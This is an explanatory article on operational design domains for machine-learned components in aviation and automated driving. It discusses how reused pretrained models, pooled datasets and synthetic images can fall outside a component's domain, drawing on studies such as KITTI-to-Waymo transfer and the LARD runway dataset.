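# Operational design domains and the reuse of pretrained models and pooled training data in safety-critical systems

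## What an operational design domain is and how data and models come to be reused

An operational design domain (ODD) is a statement of the conditions under which a system, or a machine-learned component inside it, should work. *Context-Aware Input Selection Using Operational Design Domain* (Torens, Schirmer and Durak, 2026) considers an unmanned aircraft that has to land without hurting anyone. A learned component searches its camera images for people on the ground. If the developers trained that component only on images from low altitude, they must restrict its ODD to low altitude, because they cannot assume it will find people from higher up. Similarly, they must restrict a component trained only on high-altitude images to high altitude.

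The aircraft is hypothetical, and nobody has measured how well such a detector works at height. It might work well. The restriction exists because the developers have evidence only for the conditions their images cover.

A team could add high-altitude images to its existing data, or combine its model with somebody else's high-altitude model. Torens and colleagues warn that there is no straightforward way to fuse two trained models into one that is reliable at both heights. The team could train a new model on both sets of images, but would have to repeat the development and certification cycle. Some of the data work carries over. The team must still redo the harder part, learning assurance, which is aviation's term for the evidence that training has produced a model that meets its requirements. Torens and colleagues propose keeping both detectors and switching between them in flight.

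### Two definitions

The term comes from the car industry. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, reproduces the definition in SAE J3016, the standard that sorts driving automation into levels. The standard defines an ODD as the operating conditions in which "a given driving automation system or feature thereof is specifically designed to function". These conditions include weather and other features of the environment, geography, time of day, and the traffic or road features that must be present or absent. For example, a driving assistant's ODD might be motorways in daytime and good weather.

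Engineers in rail, logistics and robotics have adopted operational design domains, partly because a narrow domain makes a high degree of automation feasible. Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Systems on a Leash* gives driverless underground trains and robots in safety cages as examples.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) kept most of the SAE wording but changed what it applies to. In EASA's *Concept Paper*, the 2024 guidance for machine learning in aviation, the ODD belongs to an "AI/ML constituent", or ML constituent for short. This is a bounded group of hardware and software items that contains one or more machine-learned models and the processing that prepares their inputs and handles their outputs. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, attribute the change to the role of data. Choosing training images requires knowing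 which images the component will receive, and a description of where the whole vehicle may drive is too coarse for that.

EASA's definition covers a set of operating parameters, each with a range and a distribution, and allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another. The distribution matters a good deal for reuse. In a hypothetical case, a camera's ODD runs from dusk to noon, and a fifth of the flights take place at dusk. A dataset with thousands of noon images and six dusk images would be within the range but far from the distribution.

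Torens and colleagues give the idea of a domain a precise form. An ODD *O* is a set of constraints, and a state *s* of the system satisfies it exactly when every constraint holds in that state:

*s* ⊨ *O* ⇔ *c*(*s*) = true for every *c* ∈ *O*

One of the paper's examples is a laser altimeter whose ODD requires an altitude below 15 metres and a speed below 10 metres per second. The instrument is inside its domain at 14 metres and 8 metres per second, but at 15 metres and 9 metres per second it is outside because of its altitude, although the speed is still acceptable. For the person detectors, the paper uses three invented domains: 0 to 20 metres at speeds up to 5 metres per second, 20 to 50 metres at up to 15, and 40 to 60 metres at up to 15. Writing the limits down makes gaps visible. For example, an aircraft at 15 metres moving at 10 metres per second is in none of the three domains.

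The formula determines whether a single state lies inside the domain. It does not specify a distribution, so a dataset can fall short of EASA's definition even if every record satisfies the formula.

### From the real world down to the model

Several domains lie between the world and a learned model, and each usually leaves something out. The widest is the set of real-world conditions that a system may encounter, which ISO 34503, the international standard for describing a driving ODD, calls the target operational domain. As Cappi and colleagues read the standard, nobody can specify these conditions completely. Designers choose an ODD as close to them as they can, and must also make sure the system switches off outside it. ISO (2023) intends the standard mainly for level 3 and level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves only under stated conditions. A level 5 vehicle could drive anywhere, so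 its ODD has no limits.

Aviation engineers start from a document, the operational domain, which specifies all the foreseeable operating conditions of the whole product. They then allocate it to the product's parts, as they do with other requirements. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an example flight envelope, the permitted combinations of altitude and Mach number (airspeed relative to the speed of sound).

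- The operational domain of the aircraft is the whole envelope, for all phases of flight.
- An ML-based subsystem handles takeoff only, so its ODD is the bottom part of the envelope.
- The ML constituent inside it receives Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet.
- The model inside the constituent starts at sea level, because the developers have too little takeoff data from below it.

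The model's domain thus excludes takeoffs below sea level because data is lacking, but the constituent is still responsible for them. It has to recognise these takeoffs and handle them without the model. Kaakai and colleagues also identify a complication at the upper end of the range, since heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. Either the designers meant to exclude these aircraft, or they missed a requirement and will discover in service that the actual domain extends to Mach 0.5.

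A constituent's ODD usually lies within the product's operational domain, but EASA exceptionally permits developers to give one or a few parameters a wider range in the ODD if this improves the model's performance. Data from beyond the product's operating conditions can therefore belong in a training set, but someone must have decided to include them and recorded why.

People write all of these domain descriptions, and Ryan and McDermid (2024) argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that the domain a model can actually handle may differ, since the model works on arrays of numbers and has no grasp of the setting. Fog and rain are hard for people but may or may not be hard for a given network, while one object detector reported a bus when shown a painted wall that no person would mistake for a vehicle. They propose probing the trained model for its real limits and correcting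 the written domain to match, though theirs is a position paper and they admit they do not know how feasible this is. Their objection holds even so, because a carefully written ODD is evidence of what the designers intended, and only tests can show what the model does inside it.

### Training, testing and distribution shift

A machine-learned model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In supervised learning, the usual method for detectors like the one on the drone, developers supply examples with the right answers, called labels. An algorithm then changes the weights step by step to reduce the difference between the model's outputs and the labels.

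Developers divide their examples into three sets. They use training data to set the model's weights and validation data to choose settings that training does not determine, such as the number of layers in the network. (Safety engineers also use "validation" to mean checking that they are building the right thing.) They use test data to measure the finished model's performance. EASA wants the test data to share no records with the other two sets and to have a degree of statistical independence from them. A team that trains its own model from scratch can arrange this, but it is harder when the model has already been trained on someone else's data.

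Pretraining is that earlier round of training, typically on a larger and more general collection. Fine-tuning continues the training on data for the new task. EASA calls the combination transfer learning and says it suits images because the early layers of a deep network learn to detect edges, colours and changes in intensity, which many tasks have in common. The final layers learn what is particular to one task, so developers often freeze the early layers and retrain the rest.

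A good test score is evidence of good performance in service only if the data in service resemble the test data. EASA defines generalisation as good performance on unseen data *from the same distribution* as the training data. When data in service come from a different distribution, the difference is called distribution shift. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) traces it to three causes. The training data may cover part of the ODD poorly or not at all, they may come from a simulation that differs from the real scene, or the mix of cases may change. A change in the mix can increase errors because training tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, so the model makes more errors where those rare cases are more common.

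Medical imaging systems often encounter a different mix of patients in use than in training. For example, developers train a system on scans from a university hospital, and then a hospital that treats mainly veterans or people from rural areas adopts it. Every new patient might fall within the stated ranges for age, scanner and diagnosis, but the proportions within those ranges are different, so the error rate changes.

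### What teams reuse, and why

The form of reuse that takes the least work is to use a finished model, bought or open source, without changing it. The team then needs data only for testing, but the model also comes with functions the team does not need. Cappi and colleagues note that general object detectors can find pedestrians, vehicles and many other objects in one image, whereas their own landing task requires finding only a single runway. EASA expects developers to deactivate the functions they do not use.

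Fine-tuning a pretrained model takes more work and is common practice in computer vision and language processing. The team chooses the new training data, but the starting weights still come from data that somebody else selected.

Pooling brings in data rather than a model, by merging datasets from several sources into one training or test set. EASA mentions open-source collections, weather data supplied under contract by a meteorological office, and databases shared among aviation organisations. In the drone example, pooling would mean adding another group's high-altitude images to the low-altitude ones. The added images would reflect that group's cameras, flight areas and labelling rules.

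Synthetic data come from a simulation or an algorithm. They are reuse in a loose sense, since the images are new but the simulator usually is not. Cappi and colleagues built their runway dataset partly with Google Earth Studio and Microsoft Flight Simulator, neither of which was made for certifying a landing system. They also added real landing videos from YouTube.

The remaining form of reuse, moving an approved model unchanged to a new site, looks the safest. EASA's examples are a function approved for one airport that now needs approval for another, and a tool for resolving conflicts between aircraft that moves from one air traffic control centre to another, perhaps within the same organisation. EASA expects such a move to shift the boundaries of the ODD without adding new parameters. That will often be right, but a team should check it at each site, because the ODD may omit a condition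 that never varied at the first airport. An approved model can also be reused for a new task instead of at a new site, as when an aircraft detector has to start detecting drones.

Teams take these routes mostly because they don't have enough data. Cappi and colleagues found no open dataset for vision-based landing when they began. Even where recordings exist, labeling them takes a lot of work. For object detection, a person has to draw and label a box around every object in every training image, and a missing or badly placed box can damage the model's performance. Dangerous situations are too rare for developers to record enough of them, so, according to the National Academies, developers often have to simulate them.

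Reuse is most attractive to teams with the least data of their own, but these teams also have little data to check the borrowed material against. A few hundred images from the right altitude might be enough to fine-tune a borrowed detector, but if a team uses all of them for fine-tuning, it has none left to test whether the detector works.

The work therefore has to begin with the domain, before anyone downloads a dataset. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, observes that EASA makes the operational domain and the ODD central to its approach but doesn't tell developers how to define them. Stefani (2026) finds that an ODD is often just a list, which falls far short of demonstrating coverage. So the team first turns the list into requirements that a person or a program can check. It checks the candidate data against them, record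 by record and then as a distribution, and sets aside test data from inside the domain that has not been used in any training or pretraining. It can then measure how the pooled data or the pretrained model affects performance, in each part of the domain as well as on average. Only after that can it decide what to keep, restrict or discard, and present its reasons to an assessor.

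## Why data that looks similar can lie outside the domain

A team that is short of data usually looks for data similar to what it already has. Another dataset may serve the same task with the same labels, its images may look the same to a person, a neural network may represent them in nearly the same way, or the averages of the two datasets may match. All of these compare one dataset with another, but a record belongs to an ODD only if it meets a written set of conditions. A dataset can be similar in any of these ways and still contain records that do not meet those conditions.

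The drone's low-altitude person detector has a ceiling of 20 metres. Aerial photographs from another source may also have boxes drawn around people, but if they were taken from 50 metres, they are all outside the detector's domain. Anyone who knows the altitude can reject these images, but data is much harder to reject when nobody recorded the condition that differs.

### Cars in Germany and the United States

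Many self-driving cars carry a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances and returns a cloud of points. A 3D detector draws a box around each car in the cloud. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, trained two such detectors on each of five public datasets and tested them on the others. One dataset, KITTI, was recorded around Karlsruhe by day in clear weather. Another, Waymo, was recorded in Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco, in varied weather and at different times of day.

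A car counted as detected only if the volume shared by the predicted and true boxes was more than 70% of the total volume they covered. The score, average precision, is out of 100 and falls with missed cars and false alarms. For unobstructed cars within 30 metres in Waymo scenes, a detector scored 85.3 when trained on other Waymo scenes and 11.9 when trained on KITTI. The drop was about as large in the other direction, from 82.5 to 13.1.

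Although the task and the label, "car", were the same, detectors trained elsewhere drew boxes of the wrong size on KITTI. These detectors were still finding the cars, since they did about as well as the one trained on KITTI once the researchers lowered the required overlap between predicted and true boxes below 40%. A LiDAR scans a car from only one side, so a detector has to estimate the car's full size from the cars in its training data, and cars in Germany, where KITTI was recorded, are smaller. The paper contrasts the Volkswagen Golf, about 4 metres long, with the Ford F-Series pickup, at about 5.

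Wang and colleagues tried several corrections on the detector trained on KITTI:

| Correction | Score on Waymo |
|---|---|
| None | 11.9 |
| Add the difference in mean car size to every predicted box | 16.2 |
| Resize the cars in the German scenes by that difference, then fine-tune on them | 53.3 |
| Fine-tune on ten labelled Waymo scenes | 70.9 |
| Give each detected car its true size | 77.1 |
| Train on Waymo instead | 85.3 |

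Giving each car its true size recovered 65 of the 73 lost points without changing anything else about the boxes, which is the best evidence that size was the main problem. It can't be used as a fix, because nobody knows the true sizes on the road.

The resizing result shows that matching averages may not be enough. Wang and colleagues achieved a large gain with a simple method, but the detector still fell 32 points short of one trained on local data. Matching the mean changes every car's size by the same amount and leaves the spread of sizes unchanged. A fleet split evenly between four-metre and six-metre cars has the same mean length as a fleet of five-metre cars. The cruder correction, adding the difference in mean size to the finished boxes, sometimes made the results worse. On Argoverse, a dataset from Miami and Pittsburgh, it lowered the KITTI detector's score from 27.7 to 9.0 because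 the detector had already enlarged its boxes slightly in response to the larger cars, so the correction overshot.

The experiment varied more than geography. KITTI's recordings come from one scanner and Waymo's from five, and the Waymo training set was about three times as large. Some later papers emphasize the scanner more. *AutoExpert* (2025) reports that a detector trained on the Argoverse 2 dataset did poorly on nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, and attributes this to different LiDAR hardware. *GBlobs* (2025) likewise finds that detectors become dependent on the number of laser beams and the vertical field of view in their source data. Car size and scanner differences can both contribute, because switching datasets changes both. *Winning Solution to UrbanTwin Sim2Real LiDAR Challenge 2026 (V2X-Real Track)* (2026) still cites the size finding as a reason to take size into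 account when detecting trucks and pedestrians.

Datasets can also define labels differently, even when the labels share a name. KITTI has 8 object types, nuScenes has 23 and Waymo has 4. *UniFlow* (2025) suggests that inconsistent categories may be why 3D detectors rarely improve when developers train them on several datasets. A dataset may also lack a label for an object. *From Dataset to Real-world* (2025) points out that a detector moved to another country may encounter regional objects missing from its training data.

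*UniFlow* itself concerns a different task, estimating how points move from one laser scan to the next. For this task, point density made little difference, and training on several datasets helped. A wide range of object speeds in the training data seemed to matter most. The same difference between datasets can therefore be serious for one component of a vehicle and harmless for another, so a team cannot judge whether a dataset is suitable without knowing which component will use it.

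### Images that look alike

People are poor judges of whether two image collections are alike. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) revived a 2011 test in which a network has to identify which dataset an image came from. They used three large collections: YFCC, which contains Flickr photographs, and CC and DataComp, which contain captioned images from the web. After training on a million images from each, a network identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

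Even a small network, with about 7,000 weights, reached 72.4%. For comparison, Liu and He drew three "datasets" at random from YFCC alone. A network could memorise which image belonged to which set, but it did no better than chance on new images. The networks in the main experiment must therefore have found real differences between the collections.

Two cameras can both satisfy a specification and still leave recognisable traces, so such differences do not put either collection outside an ODD. But the differences between these collections did affect learning. Liu and He also trained networks without labels on one collection at a time and measured each network's error on every collection. The network trained on a given collection always had the lowest error on it.

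Researchers disagree about what the networks were detecting. Liu and He thought it was largely the content of the images, because accuracy stayed high when they blurred the images or added noise, and was still 68.4% at 32 by 32 pixels. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that much of what the networks detected was the images' original resolution. Developers resize all images to a common size before training, but resizing leaves faint patterns that depend on the original size.

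To test this, they generated textures with no content and showed them to three networks trained to identify an image's source dataset. At 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 of 1,000 textures to DataComp. At 640 by 640, a size common in CC, they assigned about half to CC. Shrinking the real images to 112 pixels and enlarging them again, which removes some of the resizing patterns, reduced accuracy from about 85% to about 70%.

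Saleknia and Sabokrou then grouped the images by content, using features from a network called DINOv2 and no dataset labels. The groups matched the true sources for only 46.95% of images, which they take as evidence that the collections differ little in content. That conclusion is somewhat too strong. A simple classifier trained on the same features with the dataset labels reached 66.91%, so the features held information about the source that the grouping missed. Accuracy after the double resizing was also still 70%, twice the chance rate. Resolution clearly explains a good part of the original result, but probably not all of it.

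A team that wants to reuse images does not need to settle the dispute. Anyone can read the original resolution from a file, but people who compared only what the pictures showed would have missed it. The same problem occurs in medicine. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) found that networks could identify the source of chest X-rays, mainly from pixel brightness and texture and hardly at all from anatomy. A radiologist who confirmed that two collections showed the same anatomy would not have checked the brightness and texture that the networks mainly used.

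### Neighbours in a model's feature space

Since people miss such differences, a team might use a vision network to compare images. The network converts each image into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and images it treats as alike get similar vectors. The team could then take the images whose vectors are closest to those of its own images.

*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) found that how close two images are in a visual encoder's embedding space reflects the camera model and JPEG compression as well as what the images show. If a team searched for more low-altitude drone images, a photograph from outside the domain, taken at 35 metres with the team's own camera, could rank above one from inside it, taken at 10 metres with a different camera.

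Networks differ in how strongly they retain these traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou chose DINOv2 partly because its training tends to suppress them. That makes DINOv2 better for comparing content, but it could hide a sensor difference that matters to the component under development.

Selecting data for its closeness to existing data can also narrow a dataset. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) found that DataComp had the fewest distinct objects per image of the three collections Liu and He used, possibly because DataComp's creators selected images close to those in ImageNet, an older collection in which one object tends to fill the picture. If a team's existing images show mostly lone pedestrians, the images closest to them may well show lone pedestrians too, and the dataset will still lack the crowds that the ODD also includes.

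### Seven categories of data

Kaakai and colleagues sort data by its relation to the ODD rather than by its resemblance to other data. They illustrate their categories with the takeoff function described earlier. The examples below use the model's domain, which covers speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from sea level to 15,000 feet.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
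| Edge case | On the boundary, with exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination the function must handle | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination outside the intended use | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet |
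| Inlier | Inside the domain only because of a data-handling error | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet, recorded as 2,000 feet |
| Novelty | Inside the domain by its declared parameters, but outside once a missing parameter is added | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in warmer air than the training data |

The paper defines corner cases inconsistently. Its formal definition requires at least one parameter to be at its limit, which would make every edge case a corner case. A later passage requires two or more, and the examples fit that version. The paper also uses "inlier" to mean an error that looks like a normal data point, whereas statisticians ordinarily use the word for the normal data point itself.

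A record's category depends on the domain. Mach 0.1 at sea level is an edge case for the model but nominal for the constituent, whose domain continues down to −1,300 feet. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is an outlier for the model and a feasible corner case for the constituent. A team that reuses takeoff records therefore has to decide which domain to check them against. Low-altitude records that are useless for training the model may be what the team needs to test whether the constituent hands those takeoffs to something other than the model.

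The domain's limits may also be wrong. Some heavy cargo aircraft, for example, take off faster than the domain allows, so a borrowed set of cargo flights would contain many outliers. If the product is meant for such aircraft, discarding those outliers would remove the evidence that the limit is too low. Kaakai and colleagues therefore want developers to analyse outliers before settling the domain.

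### What a range check lets through

The simplest check on a reused record compares each parameter with its limits. In the takeoff example, the novelty and inlier records pass this check, and so does the infeasible corner case.

The novelty record passes because nobody declared air temperature as an ODD parameter. Sound travels faster in warm air, so at the same true airspeed an aircraft has a lower Mach number on a hot day. A model that receives only Mach number and altitude cannot distinguish a change in speed from a change in temperature. In the example, it responds to Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet as if the aircraft were at Mach 0.225. These numbers exaggerate the effect, because at constant airspeed, air at 0°C would have to warm to more than 200°C to lower Mach 0.3 to 0.225. But the effect does occur, and a smaller error could still matter during takeoff.

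Monitoring the aircraft in flight may not detect novelty data. Kaakai and colleagues observe that if the system could recognise such data from its inputs, the designers would already have included the relevant feature in the domain. A monitor can sometimes catch the consequences if the model's output leaves its permitted range. Otherwise, protection depends on finding the missing parameter during development.

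The German car detector had the same problem. If its ODD had listed dry city streets in daylight, a 5.3-metre pickup in Phoenix would have met every condition, even though the detector had little basis for estimating the pickup's size. If the developers added vehicle length to the ODD, a program could detect the pickup as an ordinary outlier.

Adding parameters to an ODD helps, but a team can never be sure it has found them all. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) uses the description of a single road junction as an example. A component that plans the car's route needs the lanes, signs, traffic lights and other road users. A component that interprets camera images also needs the lighting, the weather, and the colour and texture of everything in view. The possibilities are practically endless at the level of individual pixels.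 The paper concludes that an ODD can only be a coarse description and that nobody can list every relevant property of the world.

Abrecht and colleagues propose using the ODD to plan data collection, and recording in many real situations so that details the ODD doesn't list vary as well. Reuse makes this harder because somebody else has already planned the collection. If the data came from one camera in one city, many of those details stayed the same throughout, and you can't tell from the files which of them matter. Abrecht and colleagues also distinguish differences in the world from differences in the sensor data, so even a recording of the right street at the right hour can be unsuitable if it comes from the wrong camera. They don't rule out other cameras, since images from several sensors, used carefully, can add useful variety to training and serve as a test of robustness.

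In inlier records, by contrast, the parameter is declared but its value is wrong. In the takeoff example, a scaling error turns 20,000 feet into 2,000 feet, and the model then learns or produces a response meant for a much higher altitude. Unit errors have the same effect. For example, a team might merge its records, which are in feet, with a borrowed set in metres and overlook the difference. A record from 6,000 metres, or about 19,700 feet, would then read as 6,000 feet and pass the check.

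If an altitude of 6,000 metres is recorded as 6,000 feet, a limit on altitude cannot catch the error, because 6,000 feet is a valid altitude. For inlier data in operation, Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing independent inputs, which also works for stored records. Air pressure at 6,000 metres is normally less than 60% of the pressure at 6,000 feet, so a pressure reading in the same record would expose the mistake, but only if the original collectors kept it.

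### Each value in range, the combination outside

In the infeasible corner case, a data point can be complete, correct and within the limit for each parameter, yet still lie outside the domain. Aircraft in the example can be at Mach 0, and they can be at 15,000 feet during takeoff, but they cannot be stationary on a runway at 15,000 feet because no such runway exists. The limits on speed and altitude form a rectangle, and this combination falls in a corner of it that the real domain does not include.

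Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat an ODD as having two parts. The taxonomy lists the parameters and their ranges, and the ontology describes how the parameters affect one another, such as how an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather and visibility. They write that the ranges are often easy to state, but the relations can be almost impossible to define in advance.

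One way to capture the relations is to draw a convex hull around the recorded data, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every point. Christensen and colleagues tested this on data from a system that warns pilots of collisions. They removed a region in which two aircraft were within 300 feet vertically and no more than 8 seconds from their closest approach, then drew the hull around a sample of the remaining data. The hull included 54.7% of test points from the removed region. Their own method, which builds the domain around individual records, included 4.2%.

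Checking the ranges of vertical distance and time separately would have done even worse than the hull. The data includes aircraft 200 feet apart vertically but with more time before their closest approach, and aircraft 5 seconds from their closest approach but with more vertical distance between them. Both ranges therefore cover the dangerous region, and the two checks would exclude none of it.

### A formal definition of similar domains

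Christensen and colleagues also give a mathematical definition of when two ODDs are similar. They represent an ODD by the region *R* of conditions that satisfy all its constraints, a function *f* that turns those conditions into outputs, and a set Ω of permitted noise values. Two ODDs are similar if and only if they generate the same set of outputs, apart from those produced by negligible sets of inputs *Z*₁ and *Z*₂:

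*f*₁((*R*₁ \ *Z*₁) × Ω₁) = *f*₂((*R*₂ \ *Z*₂) × Ω₂)

A negligible set is one with no volume, such as a single point on a line or a line in a plane. The backslash means "without", so the formula removes these sets before comparing the outputs.

The paper's example fits in two lines:

- *O*₁ has two inputs, *x*₁ ≥ 0 and *x*₂ ≥ 0, with *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 2. Its output is *x*₁ + *x*₂.
- *O*₂ has one input, *x*, between 0 and 2. Its output is *x*.

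Neither has any noise. The two inputs of *O*₁ fill a triangle, and their sum covers the whole range from 0 to 2. For example, 0.75 and 0.75 add up to 1.5. The outputs of *O*₂ also run from 0 to 2, so the two ODDs are similar.

The paper acknowledges that its definition ignores what the quantities mean, how often each output occurs and how much each output matters for safety. It leaves versions that compare output distributions or only hazardous outputs to future work. All three omissions matter for reuse. The inputs of *O*₁ could be two waiting times in minutes and the input of *O*₂ a length in metres, and the ODDs would still count as similar. If the inputs are spread evenly, a quarter of the outputs of *O*₁ are at most 1, compared with half of the outputs of *O*₂. If only outputs above 1.9 were dangerous, the definition would give them no extra weight.

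The definition is even more permissive for detectors. Suppose *f* returns only a label, "person" or "no person". The drone's low-altitude and high-altitude domains can each produce both labels, so they are similar under the definition, although the developers had to restrict each detector to its own altitudes. Christensen and colleagues intended the definition for determining whether two ODDs express the same problem. It may be useful for that, but it cannot show that data from one domain belongs in the other, since in their example a record from *O*₂ contains one number and *O*₁ needs two.

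## Writing the domain as requirements and checking reused records against them

A phrase like "landing in good visibility" is too vague to check a reused photograph against. Before writing requirements, a team has to work out what each operating condition means for the data the model receives. It can then trace every record to the part of the ODD it belongs to, and every part of the ODD to the records that cover it.

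Werner proposes writing the list as a table, in a format adapted from ISO 34503. Each row gives one attribute, its value and unit, and whether the ODD includes or excludes it. For an ML constituent, Werner adds columns for the distribution the developers expect and the sensor that produces the value. Readers will assume that an attribute missing from the table has no effect on the system, so the developers have to confirm that it has none.

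Some attributes need a row even though no sensor measures them in flight. For example, rain may affect a landing system's input only by changing the camera image. Werner still wants developers to record the weather for every image in the dataset, because otherwise they cannot show that they trained the model under the stated conditions.

### The landing approach as six ranges

Cappi and colleagues applied the procedure to Landing Approach Runway Detection (LARD), an open dataset that Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues introduced in *LARD* (2023). The intended system estimates an aircraft's position from a camera in its nose. The dataset is for the system's first network, which draws a box around the runway. A second stage then finds the runway's four corners, and the system uses geometry to calculate the position.

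The ODD starts with the approach cone, the space an aircraft flies through on its way to the runway. Three parameters describe the aircraft's position and three describe its attitude, or how it is turned and tilted. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) changed all six for the dataset's second version.

| Parameter | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Distance along the ground | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the aiming point | 280 to 6,000 metres before the threshold |
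| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° | −5.2° to −1.8° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° | −3° to 3° |
| Yaw, relative to the runway's direction | −10° to 10° | −24° to 24°, and −18.5° to 18.5° within 2,500 metres |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | −8° to 0° | −15° to 5° |
| Roll (sideways tilt) | −10° to 10° | −30° to 30° beyond 4,500 metres, −15° to 15° down to 2,500, then −10° to 10° |

The two versions measure distance from different points, so their limits are further apart than they look. The first measures from the aiming point, which is 300 metres beyond the threshold, the line at the start of the runway. It continues until the aircraft is 148 metres from the aiming point and already over the runway. The second measures from the threshold and stops 280 metres before it, or 580 metres from the aiming point. Images from the last 430 metres of a first-version approach are therefore outside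 the second version's ODD.

Cappi and colleagues added conditions that the six ranges do not express. The runway must have a "piano", the pattern of stripes painted near its threshold, and all of it must be visible. The aircraft must also be in the approach cone of only one runway, because an object detector cannot determine which of two parallel runways the pilot intends to use. They send such restrictions back to the engineers responsible for the whole aircraft, who must agree to them. The one-runway condition proved a serious limitation because, as Bougacha and colleagues note, airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic. The second version includes these airports.

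### From geometry to pixels

The network receives an image, so the team has to work out what the ranges look like to a camera. It does this by projecting points such as the runway's corners into the image:

*λ*(*u*, *v*, 1) = *K*(*RX* + *t*)

Here *X* is the position of a corner in the world. The rotation *R* and the shift *t* convert it to a position relative to the camera, and *K*, which depends on the lens and the image size, converts that to the pixel coordinates *u* and *v*. The number *λ* is the corner's distance in front of the camera.

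A runway of width *W* at distance *d* therefore appears about *fW*/*d* pixels wide, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. The second version of LARD uses square images 1,024 pixels across with a 60° field of view, so *f* is about 887. A runway 45 metres wide would appear about 7 pixels wide at 6,000 metres and about 140 at 280 metres.

With a 30° lens and the same image size, the runway at 6,000 metres would be about 14 pixels across, the same as through the 60° lens from 2,800 metres. A borrowed image can therefore be taken from an acceptable distance and still show the runway at the wrong size for that distance. To check for this, the team needs the image's resolution and field of view as well as the aircraft's position.

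Geometry limits the size, shape and position of the runway in the image but does not describe what a runway looks like. To describe its appearance, Cappi and colleagues ask experts to sort visual features, which they call concepts, by how much the detector should depend on them.

| Concept | Role in detection | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Without it, the object is not a runway | Four-sided shape, clear edges, main markings |
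| Secondary | Supports the decision but may be absent | Control tower, taxiways, parked aircraft |
| Tertiary | Should make no difference | Colour of the vegetation, mountains, nearby buildings |
| Quaternary | Shows that the object is something else | Cars or a central divider, which indicate a motorway |

The lists depend on distance, since the markings that distinguish a runway from a motorway may be invisible from several kilometres away. Developers also have to revise the lists after testing, because the quaternary list comes from objects that a trained model has mistaken for runways. Methods that show which parts of an image influenced a detection may reveal further concepts, such as tyre marks, which are useful evidence but absent from some runways.

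A team can use the tertiary list, which contains the features that should vary, when choosing borrowed data. If every runway in that data is surrounded by green fields, the team should look for others in deserts and cities.

### Four requirements and what the check found

Cappi and colleagues then state four data quality requirements, using definitions from a draft aviation standard, and check LARD against them.

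| Requirement | Meaning | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Source suitability | The source can supply data fit for the task | Unresolved, pending a comparison of synthetic and real images |
| Completeness | The data cover the ODD | Training positions filled the approach cone, with airports from around the world |
| Representativeness | The data cover each parameter's full range with the specified distribution | Training and test images had similar distributions, with few close-up runways |
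| Accuracy | Values and labels are faithful and unambiguous | Satisfied by automatic labelling |

The team chose synthetic images because labelling enough real ones was too expensive. It used Google Earth Studio, which renders views from satellite imagery but cannot produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. Cappi and colleagues did not consider these limitations critical and narrowed the ODD to clear daylight.

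The aircraft then needs another way to land at night or in rain, so this decision also has to go back to the system's engineers. When the project later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can render weather, Cappi and colleagues called the restriction obsolete. The second version still keeps the restriction because some of its five image sources cannot render weather and its developers wanted to compare all five.

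The completeness check is weaker than it looks because the plot of aircraft positions shows only three of the six parameters, leaving out yaw, pitch and roll. The training images also come from only 32 runways at 16 airports, although the test images add many more.

The published ODD gives ranges but no distribution, so it could not be used to check whether the data were representative. Cappi and colleagues instead assumed that the test set represented the ODD and compared the training set with it. But the same generator produced nearly all of both sets, so their agreement mostly shows that the generator was consistent. The generator added Gaussian noise to the middle of each range, and Bougacha and colleagues later judged that the first version's sampling produced unrealistic landings. The second version samples evenly over each range, which covers the limits better but still does not reproduce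 the mix of real landings.

The accuracy finding depends on the runway coordinates. LARD's software projects the known position of each runway corner into the image, so any error in that position carries into the label. When Bougacha and colleagues began using several image sources, they found that an open database of runway corners was typically wrong by a few metres, which was enough to make a label unusable. They also found that the same coordinates could appear in different places in different tools. They had to build a separate set of corrected coordinates for each source. A team that renders the same approaches in a sixth tool would have to correct the coordinates for that tool too.

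### Real footage without distances

LARD also contains frames from landing videos on YouTube, 103 at first and more than 1,800 since. People labelled the corners by hand, because the videos came without camera data or the aircraft's position relative to the runway. Ducoffe and colleagues assume that commercial landings are "by definition" inside the approach cone, but a commercial aircraft can exceed the cone's numerical limits, for example when it turns its nose more than 10° into a crosswind.

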